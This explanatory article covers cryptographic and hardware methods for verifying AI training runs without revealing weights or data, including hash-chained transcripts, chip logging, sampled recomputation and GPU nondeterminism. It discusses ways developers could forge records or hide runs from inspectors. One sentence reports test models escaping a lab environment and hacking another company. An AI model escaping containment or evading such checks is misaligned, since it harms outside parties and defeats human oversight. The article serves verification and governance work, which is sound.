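# Verifying Properties of AI Training Runs Without Revealing Model Weights or Data

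## What an inspector wants to know and what a developer wants to hide

Verifying an AI training run means checking a developer's claims about how it trained a model without relying on the developer's word. The developer is the company or state laboratory that trains the model. The inspector is a regulator, a treaty partner, or an auditor accepted by both sides, who has reason to doubt those claims. With unrestricted access, an inspector could copy every file and repeat the work. Developers refuse such access because a trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. They also guard the data and methods used to train it. Researchers therefore look for checks that answer one agreed question and reveal as little else as possible.

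Verification work draws on cryptography, chip security, statistics and the history of arms control, and much of it is still theoretical. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, from security features inside AI chips to interviews with staff, but notes that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about the approaches it surveys, but adds that physical access to data centers can often substitute for missing technology.

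### How a training run works

A language model is, in effect, a very long formula. It takes in text as tokens (words or fragments of words, each with its own number) and produces a probability for every possible next token. The weights are the adjustable numbers in the formula. The architecture is the formula's structure, including how many layers of arithmetic it has, how wide they are, and how they connect. Before training, the weights are random and the predictions are useless.

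Training improves the weights in small steps. In each step, the computers run the formula on a batch, a set of passages from the training data. This forward pass yields a prediction for every token and a score, the loss, that measures how far the predictions missed the actual text. The backward pass then works through the formula in reverse to calculate, for each weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the loss. An update rule, the optimizer, shifts every weight a little in the better direction. The size of the shifts depends on the learning rate, which developers raise and lower on a schedule during the run. Because each step starts from the weights the last one left, the same batches in a different order give different weights.

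A large model does not fit on one GPU, the type of chip used for training, so thousands of GPUs share the work and exchange results at every step. If one fails, the whole job may stop, so developers periodically save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and restart from the latest one. This long first phase is called pre-training. In post-training, developers continue training the model on much smaller sets of sample answers and human preferences, which turns it from a text predictor into an assistant.

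Engineers state the size of a run in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on floating-point numbers (the computer's version of scientific notation). A rule of thumb gives the total for a dense model, one in which every weight takes part in processing every token. The forward pass costs about two operations per weight per token, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass costs about four. Hence:

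total FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

### A running example

The developer in this example has a dense model of 405 billion weights, patterned on the largest model in Meta's Llama 3.1 family. The example uses that model's training figures only because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) made them public, and larger runs have followed. Meta also released the weights, so it has little left to hide about the real model, but the developer in the example keeps its weights, data and methods secret.

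| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Weights | 405 billion, in 126 layers |
| Training text | 15.6 trillion tokens |
| Computation | 3.8×10^25 FLOP |
| Hardware | 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs |
| Sustained speed per GPU | 400 trillion FLOP per second, 41% of peak |
| Batch size | 4 million tokens at the start, 16 million for most of the run |
| Weight updates (arithmetic) | about 1.15 million |
| Running time without breaks (arithmetic) | about 67 days |
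| One checkpoint, weights only | 810 GB |

The rule of thumb reproduces Meta's total, since 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion comes to 3.8×10^25. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, a checkpoint of the 405 billion weights takes up 810 GB, the figure Collabnix lists for loading the model. A checkpoint from which training can resume is larger, about 2.4 TB at the same precision, because the optimizer keeps two running averages for every weight.

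Real runs are also messier than a simple sequence of steps. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days of pre-training, 419 of them unexpected, and traced about 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Six came from silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong number without raising an error. An inspector therefore cannot treat a gap or an odd value in a run's record as proof of cheating.

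The developer states that the run stayed under 10^26 FLOP, that the model outside evaluators tested is the one the run produced, and that the training data included no text from any work on an agreed exclusion list.

### Three kinds of claim and the secrets behind them

**The size of the run.** Suppose the inspector knows only how many GPUs the developer has and how long they ran. The GPUs in the example ran at 41% of their peak speed. At full speed, they would have delivered about 9.3×10^25 FLOP in the same 67 days, and adding time for interruptions (Meta reported more than 90% effective training time) could bring the figure to roughly 10^26. Counting chips and days therefore narrowly fails to settle the claim. The inspector also has to learn what the chips were doing and how efficiently, and developers do not like to share details of efficiency they worked hard to achieve.

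An exact FLOP total can let a rival estimate roughly how large a model is. Before its main run, Meta trained small models using between 6×10^18 and 10^22 FLOP each, fitted a curve to the results and extrapolated it. The predicted optimum for 3.8×10^25 FLOP was 402 billion weights and 16.55 trillion tokens, close to what Meta then used. A rival who learns the total can make the same calculation. Confirming only that the total is under 10^26 reveals much less.

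The reported amount of computation also depends on what is counted. The recitals of the EU's AI Act include pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, so a developer who counts only the main run could report a smaller number in good faith. Some computation may also go undeclared if the developer continues training in a data center that the inspector doesn't know about. Baker and colleagues treat the search for undeclared computing as a separate task from checking declared runs, and cryptography applied to the declared run cannot replace it. They also distinguish the technical rule from its purpose, since proof that a model took fewer than some number of operations does not establish that the model is safe.

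An inspector wants to know which model the evaluators tested. Tests for dangerous abilities are useful only if the developer did not substitute a less dangerous model, and Scher and Thiergart name this as one of the main difficulties in evaluating another country's models. Checking for a substitute takes more than comparing two files, because developers produce many files on the way to a product. Meta made its final pre-trained model by averaging several checkpoints from the last stretch of the run, so the result matched no single checkpoint. It then did six rounds of post-training, with more averaging. The version at 8 bits per weight, which takes up 405 GB, also differs from the 16-bit original. A usable identity claim therefore has to state which file the evaluators tested and which operations produced it from the output of the training run. The developer wants to hide the weights most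 of all, and its post-training methods almost as much.

**The content of the data.** Showing that a text was absent from the training data is harder than showing that it was present, because the developer has to account for all 15.6 trillion tokens instead of pointing to the text. Meta's paper makes a small claim that something was absent, namely that the data for the final phase included no training sets from commonly used benchmarks, and readers have to trust Meta that it is true.

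Data preparation makes such a claim harder to define precisely. Meta removed duplicate documents, deleted lines that appeared more than six times in a group of 30 million documents, and stripped formatting marks, so a passage in a batch may no longer match its source letter for letter. Before any test begins, the parties have to agree on whether a near copy, a translation, or a summary written by another model counts as excluded text. Meta also changed the mixture during the run, adding non-English text, mathematics and recent web pages and cutting back sources it had come to consider poor. A list of the files on disk at the start would therefore not describe what the model was trained on.

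Data may be the secret that developers value most after the weights. The Llama Team attributed its gains mainly to better and more varied data and to larger scale, and kept the architecture close to that of earlier models. It found its data mixture (about half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code, 8% multilingual text) through repeated experiments. Developers may also worry about what a reader would find in the data, such as personal information or works whose owners might sue.

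People disagree about how much of this a developer needs to hide. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues point out that OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture, training recipe and data in detail as recently as 2020. They argue that, except for specific recent breakthroughs, most leading companies in the United States and China probably already know the field's general technical methods, so publishing them would hardly change the competitive balance. If they are right, a developer could show an inspector a good deal of routine information with little competitive harm. It would still need to protect the weights and the newest parts of the recipe (the learning rate schedule, the order and filtering of the data, and the post-training procedure). A check can expose these parts of the recipe even if the weights never leave the developer's premises.

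### From warhead inspections to compute thresholds

Arms control negotiators faced this conflict long before AI. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* (2026) describes the test-ban talks of early 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Seismograph readings could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and an inspector sent to check could also spy. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

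The problem was harder with warheads, because the radiation that shows a container holds weapons plutonium also carries information about the weapon's design. From 1996, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a solution called an information barrier. Detectors take the full measurement inside a closed system, a computer in the same system compares it with values both sides agreed on in advance, and the inspector sees only a red or green light. The host needs to trust that the equipment doesn't leak the measurement, and the inspector needs to trust that the host hasn't rigged the light.

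Several methods for AI follow the same plan but replace the box with a secure enclave, a sealed region of a chip. The article in War on the Rocks calls for a similar property, "filterability," which means that inspectors should receive the compliance answer separately from everything else, and the inspected party should be able to check what the inspectors collected and kept. Its author concedes that nobody knows whether this can work for frontier computing against a determined state. Enough answers, even narrow ones, may let an observer infer the timing of a laboratory's experiments.

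Today's AI rules have no such apparatus. They set computation thresholds and rely on developers to report on themselves. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is among the most capable if its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP, which brings extra duties. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to reach it, and PPC Land reported that the provider supplies both the estimate and the method behind it. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a US reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the same number in its frontier AI law later that year. The model in the running example is at nearly four times the European threshold and well under half the American one.

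Self-reporting works tolerably well when a developer gains little from a false report. The incentive to misreport grows if crossing a line means having to stop, and in 2026 people inside the industry began to ask for the means to slow down. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for a slowdown. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported that OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that two of its test models had escaped a lab environment and hacked another company. OpenAI and Anthropic both responded favourably to the letter. Fist and colleagues then included verification technology among their seven policy areas, as a way to make agreements possible between parties that distrust each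 other. Governments have moved more slowly, and none of the following announcements provides for the inspection of a training run. In September, Washington and Beijing announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to government statements quoted by ChinaTechNews.com Staff (2026) in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. By November the US also wanted to share good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that month in Shenzhen that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement included the agreement, and that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

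### Terms from cryptography

Cryptographers have tools for proving things about secret data, and a few terms recur in nearly every method.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The widely used function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a hash of 256 bits, or 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. Anyone trying to recover a file from its hash has to guess the file and test the guess.

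An inspector could use plain hashes to test guesses about the training data. If a developer handed over a hash of each training document, the inspector could hash a famous novel and look for a match. To prevent this, the developer makes a commitment by adding a long random number to the data before hashing. The developer cannot later produce other data that fit the commitment, and the inspector learns nothing about the data from it. To open the commitment, the developer hands over the data and the random number, and the inspector repeats the hash and checks that it matches.

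Opening a commitment to an 810 GB checkpoint would mean handing over the model. A Merkle root avoids this. The developer cuts the file into blocks, hashes each block (with a random number, if the block must stay hidden), then hashes the hashes in pairs until one remains. With one-megabyte blocks, the checkpoint has 810,000 blocks, and 20 rounds of pairing reduce them to a single 32-byte root. If the inspector later asks for one block, the developer sends it with the 20 neighbouring hashes on its path to the root, which total 640 bytes. The inspector recomputes the path and checks whether it ends at the root received earlier, while the other blocks stay secret.

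A standard example shows two properties of proofs, soundness and zero knowledge. A developer claims that two balls differ in colour, and the inspector is colour-blind. The inspector hides the balls, swaps them or leaves them, shows them again and asks whether they changed places. If the colours differ, the developer always answers correctly. If they are the same, the developer has to guess and is right half the time, so a false claim passes 20 rounds with a probability of about one in a million. A proof is sound when a false claim passes only with negligible probability, and more rounds make that probability as small as needed. The inspector is convinced that the colours differ but does not know which ball is red. A proof is zero-knowledge when it reveals that the statement is true and nothing more. For a training run, the statement might be that one committed set of weights follows from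 another by a correct update on a committed batch.

A commitment by itself proves much less than this. It shows that the data have not changed since the developer committed to them, but not that the developer trained on them. The developer in the example could commit to a clean collection of text and train on a different one. To connect the committed data to the finished weights, the inspector needs a record made during the training run.

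## Recording a training run so that it cannot be rewritten later

A useful record lets someone else repeat any part of the run. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) calls such a record a training transcript. It contains the settings (including the program code and the random seeds), the batches of data in the order the model saw them, and the checkpoints. The developer keeps the transcript and gives the inspector only commitments to it. A commitment that arrives months after the run proves little, because the developer has had time to write a different transcript. The inspector therefore needs commitments at the start, throughout the run and at the end.

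### Commitments from start to finish

Before the first update, the developer commits to the architecture, the training program, the learning rate schedule and the data. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) also includes the software library versions, the type of chip and its driver in its list of what a signed training record should contain. Chips and libraries round numbers differently, so anyone who repeats the calculation later needs the same set-up to come close to the same result.

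The starting weights need their own rule, because otherwise a developer could present a long run as several short ones, each starting from the weights the previous one ended with. A developer could split the run in the example into four runs of 9.5×10^24 FLOP, each below the European threshold. Shavit proposes that the developer generate the starting weights from a short seed with a publicly known random number generator. Anyone who later learns the seed can generate the same weights and confirm that the run began from random values, not a partly trained model.

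Data is harder to commit to in advance. Meta changed its data mixture during the run, and a developer who does the same would have to commit to the data in parts, each before the first batch that uses it. Shavit says he does not know how to extend early commitment to some kinds of reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on its own attempts at a task, which do not exist beforehand.

During the run, the developer links the checkpoints in a hash chain:

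entry n = hash(entry n−1, commitment to checkpoint n, commitment to the batches since checkpoint n−1)

Each entry depends on the one before it, so altering an early checkpoint changes every later entry. An inspector who holds only the latest 32-byte entry can therefore detect a change anywhere in the history. If the developer in the example saved a checkpoint every 1,000 updates, it would add an entry about every 84 minutes and finish with roughly 1,150 of them. Each checkpoint would take up 2.4 TB, including the optimizer's averages. Together they would take up about 2,800 TB, or roughly 1% of the storage system that Meta describes in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*.

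At the end of the run, the developer commits to the final weights and the operations that produced them. A simple chain of entries may not be enough to record those operations. In post-training, Meta averaged models from experiments that had used different data or settings, so the entry for an averaged model has to point to several parent models.

*OVIG* (2026) checks training that a customer has outsourced to a provider, using only commitments made at the end of the run. The provider posts one Merkle root over the final model and another over the ordered checkpoints before the protocol chooses which stretches of training to audit, so it cannot change a checkpoint after learning that auditors will open it. It could still have rewritten checkpoints before posting the roots, but the task is public and fixes the batch order in advance, which limits what the provider could invent. This safeguard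 is missing when a developer keeps its data secret, so an inspector has more reason to insist on commitments during the run.

Someone other than the developer has to hold the hashes. The simplest arrangement is for the developer to send each entry to the inspector as it is created. Since a commitment hides its contents, the developer can also send copies to a neutral body or a public log, which protects the developer if the inspector later produces an altered entry. Shavit prefers to have the chips do the logging, so that nothing depends on the developer sending entries.

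### Shavit's proposal

Shavit's design is meant to let an inspector find a training run that a developer or government is trying to hide. Every AI chip logs its own work. Each chip in a large run holds a piece of the weights, called a shard, in its memory. At random moments, the chip's firmware (the built-in software that controls it) pauses the work, copies the shard to the developer's storage and computes a hash of it. The moments are random because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in fake weights just before each snapshot. The firmware either keeps the hash in memory that nothing else can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server the inspector trusts. If the hash goes to a server, the chip resumes work only after the server confirms receipt.

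Shavit assumes that each chip logs one snapshot every ten days on average. The 16,384 GPUs in the example would then log about 1,600 snapshots a day, and a GPU that works for the full 67 days would have a 99.9% chance of logging at least one.

Inspectors then examine a random sample of the developer's chips, on site or at a neutral location. They compare each chip's serial number with the one they asked for, read the logged hashes and look for physical signs of tampering. Suppose a hidden run used a share q of the developer's chips, and each of those chips has a probability w of holding a snapshot from it. The probability that s sampled chips all miss the run is

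(1 − q × w)^s

A developer with 100,000 chips would need 16% of them to hide a run like the one in the example. Inspecting 13 chips would detect the run nine times out of ten. Using fewer chips for longer hardly helps, because inspectors keep coming back. Shavit calculates that the chance of detection drops by less than 5% even if the run takes 100 times as long.

Catching smaller runs takes much more work. Shavit estimates that inspectors would have to examine 232,000 chips a year to catch any run of about 10^25 FLOP among ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

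For every hash on the sampled chips, the developer must then supply a committed transcript of the run that put the hashed shard on that chip. The developer loads the stored shard and the relevant part of the transcript in a data center that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. Computers there check the shard against the logged hash and repeat the stretch of training that led up to it, allowing for small differences because GPUs do not repeat such calculations exactly. They report only whether the check passed. A shard contains millions or billions of numbers, so an unrelated run will not produce the same one by chance.

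Shavit requires a transcript for every logged snapshot, including those from small experiments, because a shard alone does not show whether it came from a large or small run. If the developer cannot or will not explain a hash, the inspector treats this the way a financial auditor treats missing accounts.

Finally, to know what to sample from, inspectors need a directory of who owns each chip. Shavit thought such a directory was feasible because fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips of the required class in 2023.

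He also points out that the firmware has no simple way to distinguish training from other programs that run on AI chips, such as climate simulations, or to identify which part of the memory holds weights. Until someone finds a reliable test, some chips have to be exempt from logging, and the guarantee covers only the rest.

### Systems built since 2023

The logging hardware is still a research project. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates both Shavit-style transcript checks and a related design called FlexHEG as "requires R&D". In FlexHEG, a separate processor shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and records its activity. Progress has come mainly from software and from security components already in servers.

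Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, built the most complete system for recording a run. It adds a signed entry to a hash chain at every weight update. Hashing all the weights that often would be slow, so the program multiplies each layer's weights by a fixed set of random directions and hashes the result, a much shorter list of numbers called a sketch. Altering only a few weights changes the sketch, so a cheater who wants to leave it unchanged has to adjust a great many weights at once. The system also repeats a random 1% of the updates while training continues, and such a widespread change is easier to catch in those repeats.

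Liu and Sharma tried to defeat their own sketch by training a model of 100 million weights to behave differently on chosen texts without changing the sketch. The sketch exposed every attempt they report. For a model of 2.02 billion weights on two GPUs, recording and spot checks made training at most 19% slower and increased memory use by at most 11%. The model in the running example is 200 times larger than this one and uses more than 8,000 times as many GPUs.

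The system is designed for researchers who publish their work, which limits its use for secret models. Checking a record requires the complete starting state and the final weights. Confirming that a text was left out of training also requires the training data. The developer in the example could not use the system in this form to prove anything about the exclusion list.

*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, a prototype that relies on the Trusted Platform Module, a security component on most server motherboards. The module stores hashes of the machine's firmware and other software as the machine starts. A signed certificate then ties the training code and data to the resulting weights. AICert handles only fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, and only with public data on Microsoft's cloud. No third party had audited AICert when the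 paper was published. *AIBoMGen* (2026) similarly signs hashes of a training job's inputs and outputs, for models that work with tables and images.

### Calculating the size of the run

With a complete record, the inspector can calculate the size of the run instead of accepting the developer's figure. Every entry in the chain refers to particular batches, and the batch sizes add up to the number of tokens. In the example, about 359,000 updates used batches of 8 million tokens and about 796,000 used batches of 16 million. Together with the few smaller batches at the start, which add very little, the total is 15.6 trillion tokens, the number Meta reports. By the rule of thumb, that is 3.8×10^25 FLOP.

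The number of weights comes from the committed architecture. This matters most for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some of the weights. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, estimates the computation behind many published models and counts only the active weights. One of these models, Trinity Large, has 400 billion weights, with 13 billion active for each token. Training on 17 trillion tokens therefore took an estimated 1.3×10^24 FLOP. Counting all the weights would make the estimate about 30 times higher and wrongly put the model above the European threshold.

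The rule of thumb also leaves out attention, the part of the calculation that relates each token to those before it. The work it takes grows with the square of the passage length, and near the end of its run, Meta trained on about 800 billion tokens in passages of up to 128,000 tokens. For a developer close to a limit, the parties would have to agree on a more exact formula.

The inspector can compare the result with the hardware, which took 67 days in the example. If the record claimed that 5,000 H100s had done the work in that time, the inspector would know it was false, because that many chips would need 90 days even at full speed.

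*A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023) lists 30.84 million GPU-hours for the Llama model in an updated table, or 78 days on 16,384 GPUs, which suggests a longer run. Interruptions could explain about a week of the difference, and the total may include post-training. An inspector would still ask about the difference, because 11 days on this many GPUs is enough for about 6×10^24 FLOP, roughly what it takes to train a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens.

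### Records of work that never ran

A hash chain proves the order of its entries and that nobody has changed them since, but not that any chip did the work they describe. A developer could train on forbidden text while sending the inspector hashes of invented checkpoints on time, and every link in the chain would still be correct.

Rerunning parts of the recorded training exposes crude forgeries, because made-up checkpoints will not follow from one another. More careful forgeries are harder to detect. Shavit requires a sound method to accept genuine transcripts with high probability, cost the inspector at most J, and make any forgery cost at least F. F needs to be high because a government may be willing to spend more on a forgery than on the original run. Shavit left finding a provably secure method as an open problem. Early commitments help because the developer must fix its settings and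 data before it knows which weights the chips will log. Inspectors can also keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

To tie a record to work that took place, the inspector needs a witness the developer doesn't control.

| Witness | What it observes | What the inspector has to trust | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware on the AI chips | Weights in memory at random moments | The chip maker, and seals that show tampering | Proposal |
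| Security module on the server | Software, data and resulting weights | The maker of the module and the cloud operator | Prototype for fine-tuning |
| Program on the developer's computers | Every weight update | That the developer cannot take the program apart | 2 billion weights |
| Devices on the network cables | Data passing between chips | The joint vetting of the devices | Research |

Liu and Sharma scramble the code of their program, shown in the third row, to stop the developer from reading or changing it, and they state that they assume this protection holds. This assumption is reasonable among academics competing on a leaderboard, but a state could put a team of specialists to work on the code for months.

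Baker and colleagues expect features inside the chip to eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but warn that an inspector may not trust the supplier and that insecure chips may need replacing. Network devices could be added to existing chips. Peigné and colleagues (2026) combine such devices with zero-knowledge proofs.

Rival governments may refuse to trust any one manufacturer. In *Part III* of a series on FlexHEG, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that each bloc build its own version of the processor that guards the AI chip. All data would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie think the added cost could be modest, perhaps 10% of the chip's price instead of 5%. Both sides would still have to trust the enclosure around the two processors.

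### Runs that nobody declared

A genuine record of one run says nothing about others. The inspector has to account for all the developer's chips, and Scher and Thiergart describe how a data center could do this. It keeps a register of what its chips did, lets the inspector verify the entries, and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. The test is

unexplained chip-hours × peak speed < FLOP limit

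The GPUs that trained Meta's model belonged to a cluster of about 24,600. Over 78 days, such a cluster offers 46 million GPU-hours, and the recorded run accounts for 26 million of them. The remaining 20 million could deliver 2.9×10^25 FLOP at the speed Meta achieved, or 7×10^25 at peak. An inspector who wants to rule out a separate run of 10^26 FLOP in that building therefore doesn't need to check what the other GPUs did. If the limit is 10^25, the leftover hours are more than enough to exceed it, and the inspector needs to verify more of the register. The inspector also needs to do this if the developer might have used the spare GPUs to continue training the declared model, because the recorded run and the leftover hours could together just exceed 10^26 FLOP.

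Whether a developer has hidden other work depends on how many GPU-hours the declared run needed. A developer whose chips reach 50% of peak speed but who reports 41% could use almost 5 million GPU-hours for other work. Baker and colleagues therefore list estimating the best achievable efficiency of a given program as an open research problem. A developer could also use one piece of work to explain two sets of chip-hours. FlexHEG processors would count operations in a way that prevents this.

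Inspectors could also measure electricity use. Meta noticed that power use in its data center could swing by tens of megawatts when all the GPUs paused or resumed work together, such as when they waited for a checkpoint to be saved. An inspector could compare these dips with the times in the hash chain. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone can distinguish training from other work when a state is trying to disguise it. They find it more promising to limit the connections between chips. In their example, groups of 128 chips have fast links inside the group and only slow links to the rest of the data center. Such a group can still answer users' questions but cannot efficiently join a large training run, so the inspector can leave its hours out of the calculation without seeing any code.

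None of this covers chips the inspector does not know about. Shavit proposes an ownership directory to address this, and Aarne and Petrie would extend it to a register of factories, AI chips and data centers under an international body, with intelligence agencies looking for anything missing. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers are getting better at spreading one run over several data centers, so small sites with about 5,000 chips each could together do a run that once needed a single large site. Older chips are the hardest to bring under control, because manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands by 2023, many without the security features that Shavit's design requires. He notes that governments may be unable to find some of them.

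## Re-running sampled pieces of the training in a neutral data center

The inspector can test whether the recorded training took place by re-running part of it, a check researchers call recomputation. Hash chains and chip counts cannot settle this. Training is a calculation, so the same starting weights, batches, settings and program should produce the same final weights. If the final weights differ, either the record is false or something went wrong in one of the two calculations.

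Repeating the whole run in the example would occupy 16,384 GPUs for another 67 days, so the inspector repeats only a random sample of it. This has to happen in a neutral data center that both sides trust, as in Shavit's proposal, because using the inspector's own computers would require the developer to hand over the weights.

### From the draw to the verdict

The inspector draws the sample only after the developer has committed to the record, because a developer who knew it in advance could invent the rest. The steps are:

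1. The developer sends the last entry of the hash chain, which fixes everything before it.
2. Both sides choose the segments together. A segment is the stretch of training between two committed checkpoints. Each side commits to a secret random number, both then open their commitments, and the sum of the numbers decides which segments to repeat. Neither side can steer the choice.
3. The developer brings the checkpoints at both ends of each segment to the neutral data center, along with the batches, settings and program.
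4. Computers there hash this material and compare the hashes with the chain, so the developer cannot bring inputs made up for the occasion.
5. They repeat the segment and compare the result with the checkpoint at its end.
6. One word leaves the building, match or mismatch, and the staff wipe the machines.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes such an arrangement, in which the developer keeps the evidence itself until a challenge arrives.

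A match shows that the recorded inputs lead to the recorded weights, but not that the inputs were acceptable. If the developer trained on a forbidden book and recorded it truthfully, the segment will still match, so a separate program has to search the batches for the book.

### How many segments to repeat

Suppose a share f of the segments is false, meaning that repeating them would not give the recorded result. A randomly drawn segment is genuine with probability 1 − f, so n draws all miss the false ones with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of catching at least one is

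1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the segments are false, about 300 draws give a 95% chance of detection and 459 give 99%. If 0.01% are false, a 95% chance takes about 30,000 draws. When the share of false segments, f, is small, a 95% chance takes roughly 3/f draws. For a given f, the length of the run makes almost no difference, so 300 draws do about as well on a million segments as on ten million.

The time needed to re-run the sampled segments depends heavily on their length. For simplicity, this estimate treats every update as 16 million tokens, the batch size for most of the run. That gives 975,000 updates instead of 1.15 million, each taking the original cluster about six seconds. With a checkpoint every 1,000 updates, a segment is 99 minutes of work for 16,384 GPUs. A neutral data center with 1,000 H100s running at the same speed per GPU would need about 27 hours per segment. Re-running 300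 segments, almost a third of the whole run, would take about eleven months. If each segment is a single update, the same machines need 97 seconds per segment, plus about 48 seconds to load a 2.4 TB checkpoint over a 400-gigabit link.

| Share of updates that are false | Length of the false part | Draws for 95% | Draws for 99% | Computing time for 95% on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16 hours | 299 | 459 | 8 hours |
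| 0.1% | 1.6 hours | 2,995 | 4,603 | 3.4 days |
| 0.01% | 10 minutes | about 30,000 | about 46,000 | 34 days |

Single-update segments require a commitment after every update, which Liu and Sharma's recording system already makes. They also require the starting weights of any update the inspector might draw. Saving all of these weights would take about 2.3 million TB. The developer can instead save a checkpoint every 1,000 updates and, when the inspector draws an update in between, re-run the training from the last checkpoint before it. For 300 draws, this would take the original cluster about ten days. Saving every 100 updates cuts that to about one day but takes about 23,400 TB, roughly a tenth of Meta's storage system. Either way, the regenerated weights must be bit-for-bit identical to the originals, because they have to match a hash the developer sent months earlier.

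### Short stretches that matter

Even ten minutes of false training can matter, because in the example the model processes about 1.6 billion tokens in that time. A forbidden collection of 100 million tokens, about a thousand books, fits into seven updates. Suppose the developer trained on it and recorded other text in its place. An inspector who repeats a share s of all updates misses all seven with probability (1 − s)^7, so the inspector must repeat about a third of the run for a 95% chance of detection, or 95% of the run if only one update is false.

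Post-training largely determines how the model behaves, but it uses such a tiny fraction of the computation that samples drawn from the whole run would rarely include it. The inspector should therefore sample it separately at a much higher rate, or re-run all of it.

Sampling works better for claims about the size of the run. Chain entries reach the inspector less than two hours apart, so a developer who packed a week of unrecorded training into one segment would leave a week-long gap between entries. The developer would therefore have to understate many segments to understate the total by much. If half the segments were false, sampling five at random would give a 97% chance of finding at least one.

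### Why two GPUs give different answers

Computers round after almost every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. On a calculator that keeps three significant digits, adding 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004 from left to right gives 1.00, because each small number is rounded away. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total is then 1.01. GPUs keep about seven digits in 32-bit arithmetic, but the order can still change the last digit.

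In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same models on three types of Nvidia GPU, with the same software version, the same random seed and every setting for repeatable results switched on. Repeated runs on one type gave identical results, but the final weights differed between types. They explain that GPU types have different numbers of computing units, so the software divides a long sum differently among the thousands of parallel threads on each. Memory caches also differ in size and speed, which affects the order in which the threads run.

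Equipping the neutral data center with the same GPUs the developer used may not be enough to reproduce a large run. Thousands of GPUs add up their results across a network, and the order of those sums depends on how the developer divided the work. A different order can change the last digit of a result, and that difference grows from update to update.

### Accepting a near match

The inspector can allow for these differences by setting a tolerance, a maximum distance between the repeated weights and the recorded ones. Proof-of-Learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, works this way. The developer saves checkpoints during training, and a checker repeats some of the segments between them. The checker assumes that honest updates are small, so it concentrates on the segments in which the weights changed most. This helps catch short false stretches, because a developer who put another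 model's weights into the record at one point would create a large jump there. A gradual change would make many segments false, and random sampling would find them.

Allowing a tolerance takes much more storage, because hashes cannot show how close two sets of weights are and the checker needs the weights themselves. Srivastava and colleagues calculated that Proof-of-Learning would have to store 2.78 GB per update for GPT-2, a small language model with 117 million weights, to keep the rate of wrong verdicts low. The tolerance also has to be wide enough to allow for honest differences between GPUs, and the checker cannot detect any deviation that stays within it. Several research groups have shown that tolerance-based proofs can be forged.

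### Making the repetition exact

If two GPUs can produce identical weights, the inspector only has to compare two 32-byte hashes and can treat any difference as a failed check. Two research teams have produced identical weights on different GPUs for small models, using different methods.

Srivastava and colleagues train at 64 bits and round the output of every layer to 32. Results from different GPUs differ in the last digits of the 64-bit numbers, so rounding nearly always removes the differences. It can fail when a value falls almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers, because one GPU may round up and the other down. The developer's program therefore logs the direction of rounding for values near the halfway point, and the checker's program copies that direction when its own result falls on the other side of that point. With this log, every pairing of the three GPU types produced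 identical final weights, both for GPT-2 and for an image classifier with 23 million weights.

The log took up 18 to 20 MB per update for GPT-2 and 91 to 96 MB for the image classifier, though the checker used it to correct only 20 to 25 values per update. GPT-2 produced about 35 kB of log per token. At that rate, the 15.6 trillion tokens in the example run would fill about 550,000 TB, roughly twice the capacity of Meta's storage system. A model with 405 billion weights would need an even larger log because it has far more values to round per token. The developer chooses the logged rounding directions, which gives it a little freedom to influence the result. Srivastava and colleagues think this is too little to plant a chosen behaviour in the model, but they leave a full analysis to later work.

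*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) instead fixes the order of the operations. Its software library, RepOps, rewrites common language model operations so that every GPU adds the terms of a sum in the same order. Separate sums can still run in parallel, which preserves much of the speed. The table shows the extra running time for both methods.

| Method | Task and model | GPU | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
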